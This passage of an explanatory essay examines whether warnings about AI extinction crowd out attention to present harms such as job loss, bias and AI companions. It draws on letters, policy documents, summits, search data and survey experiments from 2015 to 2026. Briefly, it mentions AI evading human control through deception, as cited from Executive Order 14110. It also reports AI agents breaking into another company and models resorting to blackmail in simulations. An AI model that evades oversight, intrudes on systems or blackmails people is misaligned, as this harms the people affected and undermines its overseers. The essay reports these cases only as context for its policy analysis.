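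Crawford and Calo complained that hypothetical situations had "dominated the public debate". They meant both the destruction of humanity by AI and the trolley problem, in which a driverless car must choose whom to kill. They thought the trolley problem drew attention away from whether governments should fund public transport instead of driverless cars, and from how such cars would affect jobs. By their argument, a thought experiment about a near-term technology could be as distracting as one about extinction. They gave little evidence that hypotheticals dominated, citing Bostrom's book on superintelligence and an essay on driverless cars, but no count of articles, grants or researchers.

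They called thought experiments valuable but insufficient, and did not propose to stop long-term research. They asked funders to pay for "social-systems analysis", which would examine an AI system's effects on everyone it touches, from its conception to its regulation. In the pneumonia case, this would mean studying the hospital's guidelines and insurers' policies as well as the program.

Ryan Calo, a law professor, had contributed to the earlier project. He had signed the January letter, as the University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015) reported, and Russell and colleagues thanked him for feedback and cited his proposal for a federal robotics commission. So his criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility to anyone who worries about the future.

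Crawford and Calo's criticism also applies to the research agenda, despite its range of topics. Russell and colleagues discussed jobs, liability, weapons and privacy, but not courts or lenders that treat people unfairly because of an algorithm. They did ask how a self-driving car should weigh a small risk of injury against a large material cost, a question close to the kind that Crawford and Calo found too narrow. Some of the technical grants might have helped with the pneumonia program, since they dealt with systems that learn the wrong lesson from their data. But computer scientists led most of these projects, and few included plans to study the institutions that would use the systems.

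This gap does not show that long-term concerns caused the neglect. Research on algorithmic fairness was growing at the same time, and Crawford and Calo pointed to a forthcoming workshop on it in New York. A programme devoted entirely to reliable software could have left out unfair sentencing just as easily.

### How the press reported the letters

Crawford and Calo's complaint about public debate fits some of the headlines. In January 2015 CNET published Statt (2015), *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, which opened by saying that a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" was decades away. Live Science ran *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn*, although the article also mentioned employment and weapons. When the institute announced its grants in July, Android Authority's headline, *$7 million in grants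 awarded to projects that will stop an AI* (2015), ended with "taking over the world", and Business Insider's, *We now know how Elon Musk's $10 million donation will help ensure*, ended with AI not "killing us all". Yet 25 of the 37 project summaries did not mention AI at or above human level.

Other outlets were more restrained. The news agency AFP's report, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), covered weapons and liability for cars as well as loss of control. CIO's headline, *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, was calmer still. These examples don't show what share of the coverage was alarmist.

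Some people complained about the news coverage at the time. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticised CNET and the BBC for reporting on the January letter without quoting the researchers behind it. It blamed "willfully ignorant" journalists and predicted that readers would tire of the same warnings from Musk and Hawking, who were not AI researchers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots regretted that few news reports had been serious. Tegmark made a different distraction claim when he announced the grants, in the week that a new Terminator film opened. He said the danger of the Terminator scenario was that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". Those issues included superhuman AI for Tegmark, so he was objecting to a particular picture of the long-term risk, not to concern about it.

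Journalists had a basis for the fear they reported. Control over very capable AI was a large part of the research agenda. Hawking had said a month earlier that AI could "spell the end of the human race", and Musk had called it the "biggest existential threat". The institute's announcement of the grants also mentioned their concern about "potentially disastrous" consequences. The January letter itself named no specific danger, so a reporter who needed one for a headline could read the attachment or use what the most famous signatories had already said.

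The July letter had a specific danger in its title, and news reports used it. Common Dreams (2015) described the letter as the latest of several calls for a ban and discussed it alongside a recent human rights report. Journalists still focused on Musk, Hawking and other famous names, as the campaign noted, but they connected those names with weapons. The phrase "killer robots" was also dramatic, but the campaigners had chosen it themselves two years earlier.

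The comparison suggests that including present harms in a broad warning does little to get them into headlines. The January attachment covered jobs, liability and weapons, but the headlines about an AI takeover didn't mention them. Weapons became the main subject of coverage only when a separate letter focused on them. With only two letters and a handful of articles, other explanations are possible, including that journalists find weapons more newsworthy than research agendas.

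It is also unclear whether the headlines drew any attention away from present harms. Many outlets might have ignored a call for more AI research if it had not involved Musk, Hawking and the prospect of an AI takeover, and readers of Live Science would then not have seen the sentence about employment.

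## What followed the extinction warnings of 2023 and 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI companies to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence statement on extinction. Governments took major steps on AI within months. Another wave of warnings came in 2026, shortly before elections in the United States. Both periods give some idea of how much attention present harms get when many people are talking about extinction.

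### Two warnings and a reply

The pause letter was about more than extinction. Its signatories asked four questions, two of them about dangers that were already close. These were whether machines should flood people with "propaganda and untruth", and whether to "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". The other two were about nonhuman minds that might replace people and about losing control of civilisation. The signatories also wanted companies to be liable for harm from AI, watermarks to help people recognise synthetic content, and institutions that could cope with economic and political disruption. They didn't mention autonomous weapons, the subject of the institute's most popular letter of 2015, or people who become attached to chatbots. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures.

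The May statement was much narrower. It ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and named no present harm. In a separate document, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers called it "crucial" to address the harms that people around the world were already feeling. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, gave misinformation and malicious use as examples.

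The first footnote of the pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Its four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply on 31 March. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, and had proposed some of them in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them and steered discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds".

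Axbom (2023) quotes a passage in which the four wrote that such a letter was unsurprising from a "longtermist organization", one that gives great moral weight to the distant future. They were dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed it. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations", and that regulators should instead concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter's priorities benefited supporters of the institute that issued it, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to that institute.

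The signatories did not ignore present harms, since they asked about propaganda and jobs. A stronger criticism is that more dramatic dangers in the same document crowded those harms out, much as the 2015 headlines about an AI takeover left out the jobs and weapons in the attached research agenda.

### What the signatories worried about

Many people who signed the pause letter shared its critics' concerns. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received contributions from 37 and spoke to 21 of them.

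Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, who had received one of the institute's 2015 grants for a meeting on the future of work, "disagreed with almost every line". He signed because technology leaders were at last saying in public that AI was too important to leave to the free market. "Doomsday is not upon us", he said, and people had to deal with "the clear and present danger". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but he expected its famous signatories to attract public attention. Others hoped to hurry regulators or to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down.

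Most interviewees mentioned job loss. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, doubted that society could retrain people quickly enough and feared mass unemployment would lead to violence. Camilo Rojas, a researcher at MIT, worried about products that present ChatGPT as a "coach", because people form strong bonds with coaches. Baeza-Yates mentioned a suicide in Belgium that a chatbot may have encouraged. Phillip Isola, an MIT professor, was most worried about weapons and expected an arms race. Some signatories were thinking about chatbot attachment and military AI, although the letter mentioned neither.

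The sample is small, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge its "unabashed sampling bias". People who signed mainly out of fear of extinction may have been either more or less willing than other signatories to talk to students. Still, the interviews show that not everyone who signs a warning of catastrophe is mainly worried about catastrophe.

The interviews are weak evidence that the letter mobilised people, because these experts were already worried. They hoped it would mobilise others. Joe Kwon, for example, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to AI's risks and to proposed regulations, even if the pause never came. The experts also risked drawing attention away from the harms they cared about most, because their reputations gave the warning credibility.

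### The American order and the British summit

By the autumn, as Price noted, politicians had discussed existential risk from AI in the White House and Downing Street, and the president of the European Commission had raised it in the European Parliament. The American and British governments then acted in the same week, but with very different agendas.

On 30 October President Biden signed an order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). Its opening paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and the displacement of workers before national security. Four of its eight principles are about workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. Under the principle on workers, AI should not be used in ways that make jobs worse, subject workers to undue surveillance or cause "harmful labor-force disruptions".

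Fear of losing control of AI appears in a definition. A "dual-use foundation model" is a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could seriously threaten security. The order gives three examples of how it might do so:

- by making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons;
- by enabling powerful cyberattacks;
- by evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

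This definition mattered because companies that trained the largest such models had to report their safety tests to the government. The order devoted more space to present harms, but some of its firmest demands on companies concerned extreme dangers.

Some critics of extinction warnings were pleased with the order. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". She had argued that month that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

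The order covered present harms as well as extreme dangers, but much of the work on present harms predated the warnings. The order cites the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and its framework for managing AI risks, both published before the pause letter. The warnings may have hurried the order along or led to the parts about extreme dangers, but they can't have inspired the earlier work on which its civil rights provisions built.

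Two days later the British government opened the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. According to the government's introduction for participants and the public, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the summit would focus on the misuse of advanced AI and loss of control over it. Four of the eight roundtables on the first day discussed risks, and the government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises them.

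| Roundtable on risks | A main point in the chair's summary |
|---|---|
| Misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks | GPT-4 and similar models already made attacks "slightly easier" for less skilled people |
| Unpredictable advances in capability | Nobody can withdraw an openly released model if it turns out to be dangerous |
| Loss of control | Current models posed no existential risk, but there was too little evidence to rule it out for future ones |
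| Effects on society | AI threatened democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality |

Three of the four concerned subjects related to existential risk, although one of those subjects, cyberattacks, was also a present danger. Participants in the fourth described their own concerns in the summit's language, and the summary of their discussion calls AI's effects on society an "existential threat to democracy" and human rights.

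The organisers denied playing down bias, misinformation or "the potential for mass automation". They thought governments could best handle these at home and through existing international efforts, including those of the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. They also wanted only about 100 participants, to keep the discussion focused.

More than 100 civil society organisations complained in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI", according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, reported that they also criticised the event as "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks from systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Kate Bell of the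 Trades Union Congress, which helped to coordinate the letter, said that AI was already affecting how employers hire and fire, while workers had no say. In Amnesty International's *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), Damini Satija pointed out that Sunak had just promoted the use of AI to catch benefit fraudsters.

These groups objected to both the summit's topics and its guest list. More sessions on bias would not have resolved the objection to the guest list if technology companies had still dominated the summit.

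Some critics also objected to the word "frontier". In July 2023 four AI companies had defined frontier models as those that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called this a "moving-target term" that excluded existing models from regulation and attention. The British government's slightly wider definition covered models that "match or exceed" the best current ones, but it would usually have excluded a simple program that scores benefit claimants, even if that program caused serious harm.

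### Whether other forums covered the rest

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, defended the reasoning of the Bletchley summit's organisers in 2023. He compared the event to an international summit on the environment, which may sensibly discuss climate change instead of litter because countries can deal with litter on their own. He still counted Bletchley as some evidence of crowding out.

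The analogy fits a national welfare agency's use of a biased algorithm better than it fits job loss or AI companions, since a company in one country can sell the same chatbot everywhere. The defence also depends on whether the other forums acted. One of them, the Council of Europe, opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024.

The Hiroshima process is a more doubtful case. The British government listed it among the places where countries were dealing with other harms. But Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, name both it and Bletchley as processes that narrow ideas of safety and speculative catastrophes had dominated. If they are right, the summit's organisers were leaving present harms to a forum with the same bias.

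Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute, describe a "visibility gap" between what researchers know about AI's harms and what governments discuss. They collected 167 papers on the risks of large AI models, nearly all published between 2018 and mid-2023, and sorted the harms into 14 categories affecting individuals, society or the "biosphere", which includes the natural resources that AI consumes. Many of the papers were about bias and discrimination. Fewer focused on people's overdependence on AI systems, the category closest to AI companions.

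The review shows that researchers had documented a wide range of harms, but not how large the gap was between that research and government agendas, because the team did not count agenda topics in the same way. It also suggests that AI companions had received relatively little attention even from people who study present harms. Extinction warnings probably don't explain this, since most of the research was written before the warnings became prominent.

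The three harms followed throughout this history fared as follows in the main documents of 2023.

| | Job loss | AI companions | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Included | Absent | Absent |
| Extinction statement | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Executive order (purpose and eight principles) | Included | Absent | Absent |
| Bletchley (summaries of all eight roundtables) | Absent; organisers left "mass automation" to other forums | Absent | Absent |

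Crowding out could explain why job loss was missing at Bletchley, where the organisers chose to leave it to others. It is a poor explanation for the absence of AI companions and autonomous weapons, because the American order covered workers, consumers and privacy but also left these two out of its principles. Diplomats were already discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and few officials in 2023 thought of companions as a problem for government.

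The same warnings came before both the broad order and the narrow summit, so the warnings alone cannot have determined either agenda. The White House was writing instructions for every federal agency, from health to housing, and could draw on years of work on civil rights. Sunak was creating a new event and had to give other countries a reason to come.

Without the warnings, the Bletchley summit might not have happened. In that case, the warnings drew no attention away from present harms there, and they led to the roundtable on society as well as the three on other dangers. They also gave more than 100 organisations an occasion to tell newspapers about hiring algorithms. But without the summit, the government might have spent the same money and ministers' time on domestic rules for employers. Judging whether the warnings helped or hurt attention to present harms requires knowing what British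 officials would otherwise have done that autumn.

### After Bletchley

Later summits moved away from Bletchley's focus on extreme dangers. In May 2024 Britain and South Korea held a summit in Seoul that gave innovation and inclusivity the same prominence as safety. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and put the future of work on the programme. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Neither his government nor Britain's signed the closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. India held the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026.

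Britain's AI Safety Institute changed too. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave its mission in 2023 as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and quoted the mathematician I. J. Good's remark that it is sometimes worthwhile "to take science fiction seriously". In February 2025 ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said it would study how criminals and hostile states could use AI for weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

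If warnings about extinction had been keeping bias off the agenda, bias should have returned once ministers spoke less about extinction. Something similar may have happened in Paris with the topic of work. In London, though, ministers explicitly set bias aside but kept fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms. They chose harms mainly by whether they concerned security, rather than by when they would occur.

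The American order did not last either. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records that President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation removed both the protections against bias and the reporting rules for dangerous models. A further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under the revoked order.

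A contest between present and long-term dangers does not easily explain this, since both lost government attention. Campaigners on bias and campaigners on extinction had spent much of 2023 arguing about each other's share of that attention, but by early 2025 the total had shrunk. Economic growth and competition with China had become higher priorities, and a government that sees regulation mainly as an obstacle has reason to remove rules addressing either kind of danger.

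### Searches, followers and grants

Public attention and money are easier to measure than political priorities. In late 2023, Grunewald made the most direct attempt to test the distraction claim with such data, in an analysis Swoboda and colleagues later cited. He looked at Google searches, well-known critics' Twitter follower counts, and grants to organisations that work on present harms.

Grunewald analyzed the searches with a simple causal model. It assumes that interest in a topic such as algorithmic bias depends on interest in existential risk from AI, interest in AI generally, and other factors. Interest in existential risk depends on interest in AI generally and on different other factors. In effect, Grunewald compared times when people were equally interested in AI but unequally interested in extinction, to see whether they also searched more or less for bias. Grunewald measured the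 results in standard deviations, a unit based on how much searches for a topic usually vary. A rise of 0.3 would take interest in a topic from its average to a level it stays below 62% of the time.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of a one-unit rise in interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change in interest after the spring of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
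| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |

The estimates for bias and autonomous weapons are positive, but their intervals include zero, so there may be no effect. The estimate for copyright is negative, but Grunewald gives it little weight because people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. He named copyright as the one possible exception among present harms. However, his estimate for "AI ethics" is also slightly negative, and its interval excludes zero. Interest in autonomous weapons was lower after the spring than before it, although the model does not attribute this drop to extinction warnings.

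Grunewald called the model inaccurate and the evidence weak, because other events could have affected interest in several of these topics at once. The release of GPT-4, for instance, gave people new reasons to worry about both takeover and bias. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, journalists looking for a second opinion may have called Emily Bender, and readers may then have searched for her. The model would attribute those searches to interest in extinction, which is partly right, but it would do the same if a new chatbot had prompted both the searches and the interest. It also estimates that interest in existential risk slightly reduces interest in Paul Christiano, who works on that risk. This odd result suggests that small estimates in either direction mean little.

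Another limitation of the model would hide mobilisation. It treats general interest in AI as a cause of interest in extinction, never as a result. Suppose a frightening headline makes someone curious about AI for the first time, and that person then looks up biased algorithms. The model would attribute that search to general interest in AI rather than to the headline. Its estimates are therefore closer to the effect of warnings on each topic's share of attention than to their effect on the total.

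Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, all critics of the focus on extinction, suddenly gained followers around the time extinction was most in the news. People who argue against a warning can evidently benefit from it. But the new followers may have come for the argument about extinction and have little interest in bias.

Grants to organisations working on present harms also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and related public interests. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years to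 a programme called Humanity AI.

These sums rule out a collapse in funding for work on present harms. They do not show what share of all money for AI's dangers went to that work, because Grunewald did not compare them with grants for work on extinction, which may have grown faster. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 decisions could predate the warnings. A foundation may even have given more in reaction against the warnings, because it took the distraction claim seriously and feared that extinction would monopolise the debate.

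Grunewald disclosed that he was closer to the people who work on existential risk than to those who work on present harms. He concluded only that the data gave "some reason to think" that attention to existential risk had not reduced attention to present harms. He also came to think this question mattered less than the size of the various risks, since people who agreed about their size would probably agree about where to direct attention. That is true of how attention should ideally be divided, but a campaigner still needs to know whether a headline about extinction will help or hurt a bill on hiring algorithms.

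### The warnings of 2026 and the midterm elections

Warnings continued between the two waves. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, and more than 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In 2026 the warnings came increasingly from people inside the AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories, who included senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development. In September Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown.

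Two months later Americans elected a new Congress. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These are all present harms, or close to it. If extinction warnings reliably pushed such harms out of politics, the effect should have been most visible that autumn.

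AI was a newly prominent issue in these elections, but *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), by the publication Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well, while the industry's groups did poorly. Transformer thought strong legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

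This sequence fits mobilisation, since politicians promised to act on jobs and chatbots after the warnings. But it fits other explanations at least as well. Voters can see an electricity bill or a redundancy notice for themselves, and opposition to data centres was already growing before the company heads spoke in September. Campaigns also choose many of their themes months before an election, so some candidates may have settled on jobs before Coxon resigned. The July disclosure that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company could also have alarmed insiders and voters separately. In that case, the disclosure would have led to both the warnings and the campaign promises.

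Crowding out could also have happened without being noticed. Candidates might have talked even more about jobs if the news in September had been about layoffs. Researchers could test this by comparing how often candidates mentioned each harm before and after the September warnings, in places where local news covered the warnings heavily and places where it hardly did. If talk of job loss rose only where coverage was heavy, that would be evidence of mobilisation, provided that layoffs had not been concentrated in the same places.

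Campaign themes reflect what politicians think will win votes, which may differ from what they do in office. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and WilmerHale expects AI to top its agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Committees will then have to divide limited hearing days among chatbots, jobs and the control of advanced AI, and their members will have to explain their choices.

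## Survey experiments on the distraction claim

An experiment can help show what people would have thought if nobody had warned them about extinction, which searches, grants and campaign promises cannot show. Researchers randomly choose who reads a warning and compare those people with others who did not read one. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three such experiments in 2024.

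People who have just read about extinction should rate present harms as less serious than other people do if warnings crowd out or discredit concern about those harms, and as more serious if warnings mobilise concern.

### How the three studies worked

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024 (Study 1), 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May (Study 2), and another 4,800 Americans in June (Study 3). All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The samples were balanced by gender and political ideology, and nobody could take part twice.

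Each study had four groups. Three of them read five headlines with a few lines of text under each. The headlines presented AI as an existential danger for the first group, described its present harms for the second, and described its benefits for the third. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

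Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits, using up to three measures:

- capability, or how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome;
- likelihood, or how likely the outcome was within the next ten years;
- impact, or how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

A person's answers to these three questions can differ. Someone might think chatbots quite capable of encouraging a suicide, expect companies to prevent it, and still consider it terrible if it happened. Study 1 used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that people might be mixing likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in Study 2 and used all three measures in Study 3. None of the three directly measures how worried a person is.

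A survey can detect distraction only if it measures existential risks and present harms separately, as these studies did. A factor analysis, which checks which answers tend to go together, confirmed that participants treated the two as distinct. By contrast, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, measures perceived risk with a single scale that combines job loss, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. That scale is reasonable for comparing general attitudes to AI with support for military AI, but it could not detect distraction. If a warning raised people's fear of extinction and lowered their fear of job loss by the same amount, their average score would stay the same.

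### What the headlines changed

The existential headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible. On a five-point scale, they raised AI's perceived capability to cause it by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. Both increases remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. On a ten-point scale in Study 3, the increase was 0.31 points, which was not significant after the correction.

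The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. A P value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05, but with 69 tests, three or four would be significant by chance even if no headline changed anyone's mind. An adjusted P value is higher to account for this.

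The table shows how existential headlines affected ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the published estimates and P values, and are not adjusted for multiple tests.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Effect | P | Adjusted P | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 | 0.05 to 0.31, or narrower |
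| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 | −0.11 to 0.39 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.03 to 0.69 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 | −0.18 to 0.32 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 | −0.71 to −0.13, or narrower |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 | −0.18 to 0.40 |

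Crowding out and discrediting would both produce negative estimates, but six of the seven are positive. This pattern weakly suggests mobilisation. Only the first estimate is significant after correction, and it comes from the question that Hoes and Gilardi later considered flawed. The Study 3 estimates also come from one sample, so they may share its quirks.

In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened. This negative effect is harder to dismiss. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 narrowly misses the conventional threshold of 0.05, but it is about as much evidence as a P value of 0.049.

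One possible reason for the fall in perceived impact is contrast, since a biased hiring algorithm may look like a smaller problem to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. That would be a mild form of distraction, but the existential headlines in the same study also seemed to make present harms look more likely, and the two changes could roughly cancel out. If someone started at 7 out of 10 on both scales and moved by the average amounts, likelihood multiplied by impact would fall from 49 to 48.

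Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. The two estimates of impact are 0.53 points apart. If the true effect were the same in both studies, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred, so a difference in design may explain it. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British. Each participant in Study 2 also rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Even the control group in Study 3 therefore had to think about several catastrophes, which could have weakened any contrast that the headlines created. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the gap may still be a fluke, since it drew attention partly because it is the oddest result in the table.

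The impact question is also a blunt way to detect a change in people's priorities. Participants in Study 3 rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms. At face value, this would mean they thought a catastrophe for humanity was no more significant than biased decisions or misinformation. Perhaps many of them did not take the catastrophes literally, or had already rated present harms so high that the scale left little room above them.

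### "No effect found" and "no effect"

A nonsignificant result can mean that the headlines had no effect or that the study was too imprecise to detect one. The width of the confidence interval helps distinguish these possibilities.

For the impact of present harms in Study 3, the estimate is 0.11 and P is 0.45. A P value of 0.45 means that the estimate is about 0.76 standard errors from zero, so one standard error is about 0.11 ÷ 0.76, or 0.145. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

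0.11 ± (1.96 × 0.145) = −0.18 to 0.40

Study 3 is therefore hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.18 points on the ten-point scale, and even harder to reconcile with a fall as large as the 0.42 points in Study 2. The average rating would fall by 0.18 points if 18 in every 100 people lowered their rating by one point and nobody else changed theirs. Smaller falls remain possible, as do rises of up to 0.4 points. The interval for likelihood in Study 3 has the same lower limit.

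A reader who ignores Study 2 and relies on this interval will be too confident. A simple average of the two impact estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points, with an interval from roughly −0.36 to 0.05. Averaging two studies that disagree this much is questionable, but so is discarding one because its result is less convenient. Across all the measures, the evidence is against a large loss of concern but does not rule out a small one.

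Hoes and Gilardi state their finding more carefully in some places than in others. Their results section describes "mixed effects" on present harms and concludes that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, but their title states without qualification that existential narratives "do not distract". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, which is a fair description of the data. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, reporting that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true".

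The published effects are averages for present harms as a group, so opposite reactions to different harms could cancel out, as could opposite reactions among different people. Bias, misinformation and job loss were among the dangers that most concerned participants. A rise in concern about misinformation, for example, could have offset a fall in concern about job loss.

### What five headlines cannot test

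Participants read five headlines once and answered questions soon afterwards. People who follow the news may see hundreds of such headlines over several years, and the effects could build up or wear off. By February 2024, many participants, including those in the control group, had probably heard about the extinction statement of the previous May, so the experiments measured the additional effect of five more headlines.

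The control group read nothing, so a difference between it and the existential group could come from the subject of extinction or simply from spending a few minutes thinking about AI. A group that read five neutral headlines about AI would have separated these two effects.

Online volunteers who have agreed to a survey also pay closer attention to a headline than someone scrolling past it on a phone, which probably makes the experiments more sensitive to any effect. But participants give up nothing by rating a danger highly, so they can do it for every danger. During the pandemic, attention to climate change fell while worry about it held steady, so people might stop reading about present AI harms or campaigning on them even if their ratings stayed the same.

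Hoes and Gilardi did collect some answers that are closer to a choice. Before Study 3, they asked participants to rank dangers, rate the importance of other social issues, support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and give their views on AI policies. The main text reports effects only for capability, likelihood and impact, so we can't tell from it whether frightened readers were more willing to act. Even a rise in signatures would be ambiguous, because someone might sign a petition for "responsible" AI to prevent extinction, job loss or both.

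People's opinions can also change without a matching change in their actions. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* describes an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, who encountered competing political arguments about AI's effects on the economy. The researchers measured opinions and counted signatures on real Change.org petitions. The arguments shifted which policies people preferred, but according to the paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential". The experiment was about economic arguments, not extinction, but it is a reason to be careful about using stated concern to predict what people will do.

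Above all, the experiments tested readers' opinions, whereas most critics of extinction warnings are complaining about the choices of editors, companies and legislators.

### A longer warning

A newer experiment used far more text. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were human affects readers' perceptions of it, and found little or no immediate difference. To check that reading could change views in a single session, they also gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of seven to eight pages. It contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's report of simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Hou and colleagues kept the 97 people who correctly answered at least seven of nine questions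 about the text.

The packet made participants more negative about AI's impact on society, by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and less confident that testing can make AI safe, by 0.32 points. So an hour or less of reading can change some opinions about AI, and the small effects in Hoes and Gilardi's studies are not simply due to participants having fixed views.

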